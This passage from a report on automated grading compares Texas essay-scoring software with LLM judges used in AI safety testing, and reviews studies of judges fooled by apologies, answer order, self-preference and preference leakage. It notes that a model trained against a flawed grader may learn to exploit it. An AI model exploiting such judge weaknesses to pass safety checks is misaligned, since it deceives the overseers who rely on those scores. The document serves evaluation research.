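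Rhode Island, Vermont, New Hampshire and Maine kept open-ended questions by sharing a set of standards, a contractor and the cost of writing questions. They also tested pupils at the start of the school year on the previous year's material, which left enough time for people to grade the answers. AI developers could likewise share the cost of expert-written tests, and regulators could set deadlines that leave time for expert grading.

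### Automated essay scoring in Texas

Texas lawmakers tried to reduce the dependence on multiple choice. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3906*, passed in 2019, capped multiple choice at 75% of the questions on any state test, starting in the 2022–23 school year. The Texas Education Agency redesigned its main test, STAAR, to include six to seven times more open-ended questions, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Unlike No Child Left Behind, which had mainly required more testing, the Texas law required deeper testing.

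The agency estimated that grading all the written answers by hand would require four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Officials told the San Antonio Report that the redesign had made automated scoring necessary. Since December 2023, software has scored most of the written answers.

The agency had a reason to present automation as unavoidable, since it was defending an unpopular decision, but its account fits the order of events. Lawmakers required a more expensive kind of test, the budget didn't grow to match, and the agency automated the grading within about a year. This closely matches the hypothesis, except that the pressure came from a demand for better questions.

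The saving was smaller than forecast. An agency representative told The Austin Chronicle that it was about $9.8 million net. The Chronicle reports that the agency hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024, down from about 15,000, whereas The Texas Tribune reports a drop from about 6,000 to under 2,000. By either count, roughly two-thirds of the jobs disappeared.

#### How the scoring works

The software uses a separate model for each question rather than a general-purpose chatbot. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, describes how the contractor Cambium Assessment trains the models on answers that people have already scored. The models use features such as spelling, sentence variety and meaning to predict the score a person would give.

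The software scores every answer and sends some to people. These include a random sample of about 10%, answers with unusual features, and answers whose automated scores have low confidence. If a person scores an answer, that score is final. In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of the 9.69 million answers. Cambium retrained its models on human scores from that spring's test and then rescored all the answers, in case pupils were writing differently from those in earlier samples.

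On short answers in the random sample, the software matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two human scorers matched each other 84.8% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the software, because the final score sometimes includes an expert's correction. Essays were harder for the software to score. On a six-point scale for ideas, it matched the human score exactly on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and was more than one point off on 7% to 13%. Its average scores stayed close to the human averages, so the errors largely cancelled out across a school or a state, but not for an individual pupil.

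These figures exclude answers that were blank, off-topic or otherwise unusual. About 10% of essays received a zero under fixed rules, such as those for essays with fewer than nine words or mostly copied text, and no person routinely checked these essays. Much of the report reads as Cambium's account of its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

#### What the rescoring requests found

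Parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that they had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests by late July 2025, and that 28% of those scores had changed. In Dallas, scores rose on 35% of 5,420 tests. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that the figure in Arlington was 25% for grades 3 to 8.

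Districts pay $50 for each unsuccessful rescoring request, so they choose tests that look underscored. Scores can rise but not fall. According to the agency, the requests also included answers that people had originally scored. The 28% figure therefore can't be read as the share of all tests that the software misjudged.

Disagreement between human readers would be enough to produce many increases. In the spring 2024 sample, two people reading the same essay gave different scores for ideas between 31% and 40% of the time. If half of those differences were upward, a second human reading would raise the ideas score of 16% to 20% of essays chosen at random, even if a person had scored them first. The share could easily reach 28% when essays are selected for rescoring rather than chosen at random.

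Third grade is harder to explain the same way. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. Either the first scores had a specific fault or the people rescoring the tests applied a different standard. Scoring a new random sample of third-grade essays, with scorers who couldn't see the earlier scores, would help show which.

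Several districts had sued over automated scoring, and a court ruled against them in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show that a person's score differed from the software's, but not necessarily which was right. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and gave evidence for the state, attributed the rise in low scores to a real decline in achievement.

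In a later correction, about 27,200 pupils gained credit in September 2026 after an annual review of questions that ask for a typed word, number or phrase, The Texas Tribune reported. The essay software was not involved. An agency spokesperson said experts might, for example, decide to give credit to a pupil who typed "ferst" when the answer was "first." Fixed rules had missed answers that people were willing to accept, which is the usual weakness of grading by code.

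Texas has kept automated scoring but added more human checks. *H.B. No. 8*, from 2025, requires the Texas Education Agency to rescore a pupil's writing for free if one more point would lift the pupil to the next performance level. People must do this rescoring from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency chose to begin in December 2025, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The law also repeals the 75% cap on multiple choice but still requires open-ended questions in the writing test. An advisory committee or another independent body must find a test valid and reliable, based on empirical evidence, before pupils take it.

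### Where AI safety testing differs

Texas can check its software against many human scores because so many pupils answer the same questions. In spring 2024, the random sample alone included about 39,000 human-scored answers to each of the 24 questions. An AI safety test may ask a model 1,000 different questions, each once or a few times. People would have to grade the whole test 39 times to produce as many scores as Texas collects for one question. A developer can check a general-purpose judge with far fewer scores, but then it has much less evidence of how well the judge grades any particular kind of question.

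School tasks also change slowly. An eighth-grade essay from 2025 looks much like one from 2024, and Texas still retrains its scoring software each year. AI developers release new models every month or two, and a new model may write longer answers, refuse in a different way or mix a warning with harmful details. An automated grader whose scores matched experts' scores on the last model could do worse on the next.

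Pupils have few ways to learn what the scoring software rewards. One Austin teacher told The Austin Chronicle that she had used AI to give feedback on a practice essay because software would be grading the real one, but that is a weak form of coaching. A developer, however, can run its automated grader on a model's answers thousands of times during training and adjust the model until the scores improve. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it.

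Scorers for school tests are also easier to find. Texas recruited people with four-year degrees and trained them to use a rubric. A developer testing whether a model can help with biological weapons needs specialists, who are scarce and may disagree with one another.

Scoring errors in Texas may also be easier to catch than errors in AI testing. Parents, teachers and school districts have good reasons to appeal a low score, but nobody appeals one that is too high. In AI safety, the dangerous error is a score that is too generous, and outsiders usually can't see the models' answers. Texas rescores pupils who narrowly miss a threshold, but a safety regulator that borrowed the idea would need to have experts regrade the models that narrowly pass.

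## Experiments on errors and biases in automated judges

Researchers can find many of an automated judge's errors without knowing the right verdict. If a judge rates an answer unsafe, then rates it safe after someone adds an apology to the start, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Experiments of this kind can show that automated grading is less valid than it looks, but they can't prove that a judge is sound, because it could give the same verdict after every irrelevant change and still be wrong about what is dangerous. They also can't show whether mandates cause developers to use automated grading.

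In the largest such experiment, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. Each judge picked the better of two answers. The pairs came from three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons that human experts had also made), JudgeBench (350 items with an objectively correct choice) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs, each with a preferred answer).

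### Agreement and rankings

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. On a 100-point scale, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge, including the newest.

Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. Norman and colleagues put it at about one-third, since a judge can choose the first answer, the second or a tie. At that level, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, but its actual kappa was 0.51. The percentage leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them, so the judges probably did badly on close calls. In safety testing, close calls often decide whether a model passes. The gap was smaller on JudgeBench (24 points on average) and RewardBench (10 points).

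Judges' rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but fell 14 places on JudgeBench (15 by one count in the paper). All 21 judges fall within a 13.5-point range of kappa on MT-Bench, compared with 60 points on JudgeBench, which exaggerates such changes in rank. Even so, a judge that does well on ordinary chat may do poorly on harder material, so a developer that validates its judge on one kind of question has weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

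### Order and length

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews early research from 2023, which found that automated judges favoured longer answers, their own answers and answers in a particular position. In later studies that Norman and colleagues cite, swapping the order of two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts.

Position bias has shrunk since then, but unevenly. In the 2026 tests, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs when the two answers switched places. Because each pair appeared in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4, from 2026, was 8 points away, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

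Of the 16 judges tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B also scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1. A safety report that gave only repeatability would make it look like the best judge, although its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest of all 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability but had a position bias of 12.5 points.

Position bias matters when a developer compares pairs of answers to claim that a new model is safer than an old one. It can't affect an unsafe rate if the judge grades each answer on its own. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that the order of the answers alone could shift the rate at which a judge called one model safer than another, by up to 29 points. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the small cost of grading.

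The evidence on whether answer length affects verdicts is mixed. Earlier studies attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to length, but all 21 judges in the 2026 tests showed almost no correlation (below 0.011) between an answer's extra length and the verdict. However, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that when judges ranked eight answers to each of 620 clinical questions, doubling an answer's length went with a rise of 1.3 places.

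Neither result comes from an experiment that kept the content fixed, so the longer clinical answers may have been more complete. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to keep it fixed by having a model lengthen answers without changing their meaning. This shifted safety comparisons by less than 2.5 points. When judges saw an answer next to its longer version, most of those that showed a preference rated the longer one less safe. Length alone therefore probably has little effect on a reported unsafe rate, and might raise it slightly.

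### Repeating the same judgment

An automated judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. How much they vary depends largely on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Many evaluators assume that a temperature of zero makes the verdicts repeatable.

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this assumption on open-source safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software didn't set a temperature, so the model provider applied its default of 1.0. The verdicts on some borderline answers switched between pass and fail in up to about half of 20 identical runs. With the temperature at zero, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline answers still switched. These were hard cases, so the share in a whole test would be much lower. Evaluators can't always use this partial remedy, because Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8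 no longer offer the temperature setting.

In other experiments, setting the judge's temperature to zero also made verdicts more consistent but did not eliminate the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the newer GPT-4.1-mini. Small differences in how a provider's computers process each batch of requests probably cause much of the remaining variation.

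These random errors largely cancel out in large tests. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. Its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the prompts, but the same model won overall every time. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. It gave 86% to 90% of the answers the same score in every run, and no model's overall score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

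Random variation matters more when a model is close to a pass mark. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 960 are clearly safe and 40 are so borderline that the judge calls each one unsafe half the time. The expected unsafe rate is 2%. If the model must score below 2%, it has a 44% chance of passing on one run. A developer that ran the judge three times and reported the best result would have an 82% chance:

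$$1 - (1 - 0.437)^3 \approx 0.82$$

The errors are not biased toward either side, but choosing which run to report can lower the rate. A developer could avoid this by deciding on the number of runs in advance and publishing the average. Tamba also recommends reporting how often the grader's verdict changes between runs, which would show a regulator how many verdicts were close calls.

### Judges that favour their own answers

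Self-preference is hard to measure because the model that writes the best answers ought to rank itself first. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered the 620 clinical questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

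$$D = \text{average rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, $D$ is 2. $D$ averaged 1.22 places overall, and each of the eight judges had a positive average, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of this arises because the other judges push an answer down when they move their own up. But if every judge raises its own answer by $b$ places, the other seven answers fall by only $b/7$ each on average. An average $D$ of 1.22 therefore implies that $b$ is about 1.07, so most of the effect remains.

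The obvious remedies, hiding the names and removing the rubric, did little to reduce the bias. It appeared in the main test even though the names were hidden, and revealing them reduced it by about 8%. Without the rubric, it was still 1.26 places. The judges are probably responding to a familiar style, or to a shared idea of what a good answer contains. Models also ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, but that average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show how much a model favours its sibling. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether a model or its critics were closer to the truth.

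Other experiments found less self-preference, or a bias against the judge's own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's and three showed no clear bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), some of the ten judges gave their own answers higher raw scores and others gave them lower ones, and the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

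*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for why models seem to prefer their own answers. A model that can't solve a maths problem may choose its own wrong solution because it can't recognise the right one, and it might just as easily choose a similar wrong solution from another model. After the researchers allowed for this, measured self-preference on a set of maths problems fell by 99% on average. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, however, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

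This bias has not clearly disappeared in newer judges, since GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent model and showed the largest effect in the clinical experiment. How the bias affects an unsafe rate is harder to predict. A judge that favours its own model would presumably excuse some of that model's harmful answers and lower the rate, but the rate depends on absolute verdicts, which don't always follow rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of the competition, yet scored them 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own 0.67 points higher than other judges did. These differences partly reflect each judge's general strictness. They also concern clinical quality, and the pattern might be different for safety verdicts.

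The question matters for developers because they often have a strong model of their own that they can use as a judge. Anthropic, for example, uses a Claude model to grade Claude's political even-handedness. A rival's model would be a more independent judge, but a developer may not want to send dangerous answers from an unreleased model to a competitor.

### Preference leakage

Even if the judge and the tested model are different, the judge may have helped to shape the model it grades. This can happen in four steps:

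1. A developer has an existing model write example answers.
2. It trains a new model, the "student", on those examples, and the student picks up their style and formatting.
3. It has the existing model, or a close relative, grade the student.
4. The judge rewards the style it shares with the student, and the score rises although the answers are no better.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. They then compared the trained copies in pairs, using the models that had produced the training answers as judges.

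The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the rates both judges give that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 38%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 12 points, or 24%, above the average. The final score is the mean of this 24% and the equivalent percentage for Gemini and its student.

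The actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so leakage doesn't always occur. It was weaker when the judge was a more distant relative of the model that had written the training examples:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the examples | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
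| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Leakage also depended on how the student learned. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the related model only chose between pairs of answers for training, and there was no leakage when its examples appeared only in the student's prompt. Mixing in other training data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems.

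Asking the judge to watch for the problem is unlikely to help, because the judges recognised their students' answers no better than chance. The answers did contain detectable differences, since a small classifier trained for the purpose told the three students apart 82% of the time. In a separate test against human choices, Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge wrongly favoured the related model than the other one. An instruction to avoid bias left this figure almost unchanged (17.8 before and 18.3 after). Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

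The experiments used models from 2024 and measured general quality, so they don't show how large the effect is for current safety judges. If the effect also occurs in those judges, it would lower the reported unsafe rate whenever a judge rates an unsafe answer as safe because its style is familiar. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since developers rarely publish which models wrote their training data. An auditor could ask for that information, or have an unrelated model regrade a sample.

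### Apologies and other surface features

In one test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed judges an answer and a copy of it that began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The rest of the copy was identical, including any harmful content, so neither was safer. GPT-4 Turbo picked the copy with the apology almost every time, favouring it by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o favoured it by 83. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus nearly always gave the correct verdict of a tie.

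The second test was closer to real use. The researchers took 2,303 pairs of answers from different models, on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and added the apology to all the answers from one model. With the apology, the rate at which a judge preferred that model changed by up to 15 points. A fake citation made answers look up to 8 points less safe. A friendly offer of more help at the end made little difference.

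With most judges, an apology would therefore lower the reported unsafe rate. Models sometimes refuse and then help anyway, as Claude Fable 5.1 did with some questions about illegal drugs. A judge that gave too much weight to the refusal could mark such answers as safe.

All 11 judges in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently harder to fool. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that changing the form of a reply, but not its content, could still flip the verdicts of safety judges. Of 100 flips checked against human labels, 90 were clear errors by the judge. At least two of the paper's eight judges ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the result doesn't show how well the latest models would resist such changes.

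Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest prompting judges to check whether an answer contains something specific, such as misinformation, instead of asking which answer is safer. They didn't test this, but it may help, because an apology has no bearing on whether false claims follow it.

### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

A judge should change its labels when the evaluator changes the rules. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges different definitions of "unsafe" and had them label the same user requests. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a request for help with self-harm. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their labels, although the new definitions should have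 changed more than 15%.

They were also about equally accurate with the standard definition and with no definition, which suggests that they relied mostly on what they had learned in training. Difficulty with the instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the judges adapted more than twice as much when the researchers kept the same criteria but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Most also managed to apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models made mistakes on 15% to 45% of the harmful requests that had nothing to do with sport.

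This seems to contradict *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, in which a more lenient rubric changed judges' verdicts from unsafe to safe, as expected. The effect remained after accounting for random variation, which the researchers measured by rerunning the judges six times with the original rubric. The two experiments used different judges, rules and test items. A judge may well follow a general instruction to be more lenient but resist a rule that contradicts its training on a particular subject.

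An automated judge will underestimate the unsafe rate if the mandate's standard is stricter than its own, because it will miss violations, and overestimate the rate if the mandate's standard is more lenient. China's standard, for instance, covers content that breaches "socialist core values", and a judge trained in another country could apply a different standard without its scores showing it. A developer could check for this by having people label a few dozen cases on which the two standards differ.

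Extra information helps more when the judge doesn't already have a fixed way of classifying a request. Alloula and colleagues also tested 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Judges therefore use at least some of the information in their instructions, and a developer can update them for new slang without retraining them.

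### Disagreement across subjects and languages

Automated judges agree fairly well about obvious harm but hardly at all about risky advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o-mini's answers to 300 questions about regulated advice or automated decisions, such as predicting a credit score. The judges also assessed 56 answers about violence, crime and similar subjects. They rated whether each answer was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive, and whether it refused the request, included an explanation or gave warnings.

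The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters. Alpha for whether the English answers were safe was 0.60 on violence and crime but −0.04, slightly worse than chance, on advice and decisions. The judges' labels on the advice questions still matched 74% of the time, because most of the judges labeled nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. That position is reasonable, so the disagreement is partly about policy. A more specific rubric might resolve the disagreement if the judges followed it.

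Translation also changed some verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, labeled one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labeled the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning. Agreement between judges about violence and crime fell from 0.61 in French to 0.42 in Telugu. If a mandate covers many languages, an automated judge makes the tests affordable, but a difference in unsafe rates between two languages may come from the judge rather than the model being tested.

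In the examples the researchers read closely, Gemini was better at detecting bad content than omissions. This would lower the measured unsafe rate for answers that are dangerous because of what they leave out, such as financial advice without a risk warning.

Disagreement between judges can also affect which model looks safest. In *Style Over Substance*, all eight judges gave the same verdict on only 55.5% of replies to attempts to get around models' safeguards. Most judges rated nearly all the replies unsafe, so the models' scores were very close. The researchers then repeatedly drew new random samples of the replies. Under six of the seven language-model judges, the model that had looked safest ranked safest again in only 39% to 85% of the samples.

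### What juries and better prompts can fix

A *jury* is a panel of judges that decides by majority vote. If three judges each catch 80% of unsafe answers and make independent mistakes, the majority catches

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90%. If all three miss the *same* answers, the jury still catches only 80%. A jury therefore needs judges with different weaknesses.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested a jury made up of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because Sonnet and Llama had opposite position biases. This jury was less sensitive to surface features than a jury of all the larger models or a jury of all the smaller ones. But apologies in the answers and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts.

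Juries also work less well when judges disagree about what "unsafe" means. On the advice questions, for example, a jury would usually outvote Claude Haiku 4.5, and the result would reflect the most common policy on the panel. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well judges agree on each criterion before combining their verdicts.

The experiments point to different remedies for different errors:

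| Error | Likely effect on a reported unsafe rate | Do newer judges show less of it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | None if the judge grades answers singly | Mostly, with exceptions | Testing both orders; mixed juries help partly |
| Preference for length | Small; may raise it | Mixed evidence | Little need if the content is the same |
| Random variation | Either way | No clear trend | Averaging a fixed number of runs |
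| Self-preference | Probably lowers it, but can raise it | Not reliably | Judges from other families; rubrics and hidden names barely help |
| Preference leakage | Probably lowers it | Unknown | An unrelated judge or adjusted scores; a warning in the prompt doesn't help |
| Trust in apologies | Lowers it with most judges | Unclear | Mixed juries, partly; specific questions may help |
| Fixed definition of safety | Lowers it under stricter rules, raises it under more lenient ones | Still present in recent models | Neutral labels such as "class 1" |

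Most of these remedies cost little, since running even three automated judges several times costs far less than hiring one expert. But the judges may share a weakness that nobody has thought to test. If none of them can recognize that a particular laboratory shortcut works, all three could give a "harmless" rating to the answer that describes it. Changing the order of the answers or repeating the runs would not reveal the error.

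## How far automated judges agree with human experts

When automated judges all make the same error, only a reader who knows the subject will catch it. Comparisons with people are therefore the best evidence on whether the judges are correct, though they can't show whether mandates lead developers to use them. Many validation studies use general annotators, who can tell a refusal from a set of instructions but may not know whether the instructions would work. A judge that agrees with these annotators may still be much less accurate than an expert.

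### Favourable results

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese and colleagues tested LLM judges on chatbots' answers to people with psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. A Claude model rewrote 16 descriptions of patients from the clinical literature as messages to a chatbot, and four models answered each message. Two people checked the 64 answers against seven yes/no criteria, such as whether the answer endorsed the delusion or failed to suggest professional help.

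The two raters made 448 judgements each, and the kappa between them was 0.80. They settled their differences by discussion, and the researchers compared three automated judges with the agreed labels. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

Gemini came close to the level of a second human rater, but agreement depended heavily on the criterion. Gemini's kappa was a perfect 1.00 on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help, while the jury's was only 0.34 on whether an answer embellished the delusion. Recognising embellishment takes interpretation, whereas checking for a referral is simple. In one example of embellishment, a user wrote that hostile forces wanted to take away their magical powers, and Llama suggested creating a protective barrier.

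Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but neither rater had clinical training or professional experience with psychosis. The kappas therefore show that a judge can apply clinicians' criteria much as a careful layperson would. The sample is also small, since all 448 judgements are based on just 16 messages. Every message showed symptoms of psychosis, so the study can't show how the judges would rate answers to people without them.

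*IndicSafe* had a much larger human check, in which annotators labelled a sample of 3,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators (kappa) was about 0.64, compared with 0.67 between annotators. GPT-4o's agreement was highest in Hindi (0.69) and lowest in Nepali (0.57). By subject, it ranged from 0.71 on requests for harmful instructions to 0.56 on deliberately tricky prompts.

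The researchers also looked at the direction of the errors in a sample of 400 answers. GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless answers unsafe, which would make the measured unsafe rate about 4.5 percentage points too low. If it flagged the same share of this sample as of the full set (18.7%), it flagged about 75 answers, 60 of them correctly. On that rough estimate, it missed about a third of the unsafe answers, a rate that cannot be worked out from the kappa of 0.64 alone.

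Some of those misses may come from the instructions rather than the judge. The annotators' guidelines included a rule to label an answer unsafe if it felt "60/40 unsafe", but GPT-4o's prompt did not.

Agreement can also be high because many of the scores are obvious. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score models' reasoning and final answers from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. On 80 samples, the judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The paper counts this as 1,600 scores, one for each principle on each sample. But most outputs in the study had low severity, and an answer about fraud rarely involves child safety or the environment, so a large share of the 1,600 scores were probably obvious 1s.

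A sample of 80 is also too small to test a judge on rare harms. If a serious harm occurs in 1% of outputs, 80 random outputs have a 45% chance of containing no example of it. After this check, the judges scored the output of 15 models on 41,000 prompts each.

### When the answers change

A judge that does well on one set of answers may do badly on another, a problem known as *distribution shift*. In safety testing, the answers can change because a different model wrote them in a different style. Attacks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, can also change the answers and sometimes produce garbled text. The subject matters too, since subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

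*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined all three kinds of change. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, to four open models, both directly and with four attack methods. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of these answers themselves and hired annotators to rate the rest. The annotators first had to pass a ten-question quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

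They then ran four automated judges on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's. Another judge, JailJudge, gives each answer a score, so its cut-off can be adjusted. But for Llama's answers, it scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have worked well. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, and on several requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

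This doesn't mean that the judges are wrong about half of everything they grade, because the collection consists largely of answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already misjudged. People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, since labelling huge numbers of plain refusals would have used up the budget. They considered just 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful.

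The high agreement in earlier validation studies and the near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could both be accurate. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 answers, correctly labeling the 900 that are plain refusals and guessing on the 100 difficult ones. It will be right 95% of the time overall but 50% of the time on the difficult answers.

Because of this selection, the study provides good evidence of false alarms but less complete evidence of missed harms. In one comparison, an attack that generates many variants of a request looked the most successful, but it came last once the researchers allowed for false alarms, because more attempts give the judge more chances to flag something harmless. A developer using such a judge would overestimate how dangerous its model is. The study can't show how many harms judges miss in total, because nobody labelled the harmful answers that StrongREJECT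 had passed.

Two other features of the comparison probably made the judges look worse. All four judges were small specialised classifiers from 2024, and developers can now use much more capable general models. The human raters also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that counts only usable help as harmful could disagree with them without misreading the answer.

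One proposed benchmark keeps only the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Regulators could then compare models more reliably, but the benchmark would leave out many of the harms that are hard to recognise.

### Specialists compared with lay people

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4 as an automated judge with specialists and lay people. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 questions from their own field and chose the better of two answers to each, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten lay people per field and GPT-4 did the same. The researchers varied the order of the answers, so position bias is unlikely to explain the results.

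| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as a specialist, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Guessing between two options gives about 50% agreement. If each answer was equally likely to win, the judge's chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with specialists was roughly 0.28 in dietetics and 0.20 in mental health, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 among the specialists themselves. A developer that validated this judge with lay people would have reported 80% agreement and missed its weaker agreement with specialists. The psychosis study could have the same problem, because its raters weren't clinicians.

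The specialists' comments suggest the kinds of problems GPT-4 often missed as a judge. One dietitian objected that an answer about diabetes failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also favoured detailed answers, while the specialists worried that too much detail could confuse or alarm a client. A judge that made the same mistakes when labelling answers safe or unsafe would underestimate the unsafe rate.

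The study is small, and GPT-4 is an old model. Choosing the better of two answers also differs from deciding whether either is safe. Some newer medical comparisons are more favourable to automated judges, including the one that tested the judge of answers about surgery. That judge's explicit categories probably helped it agree with physicians.

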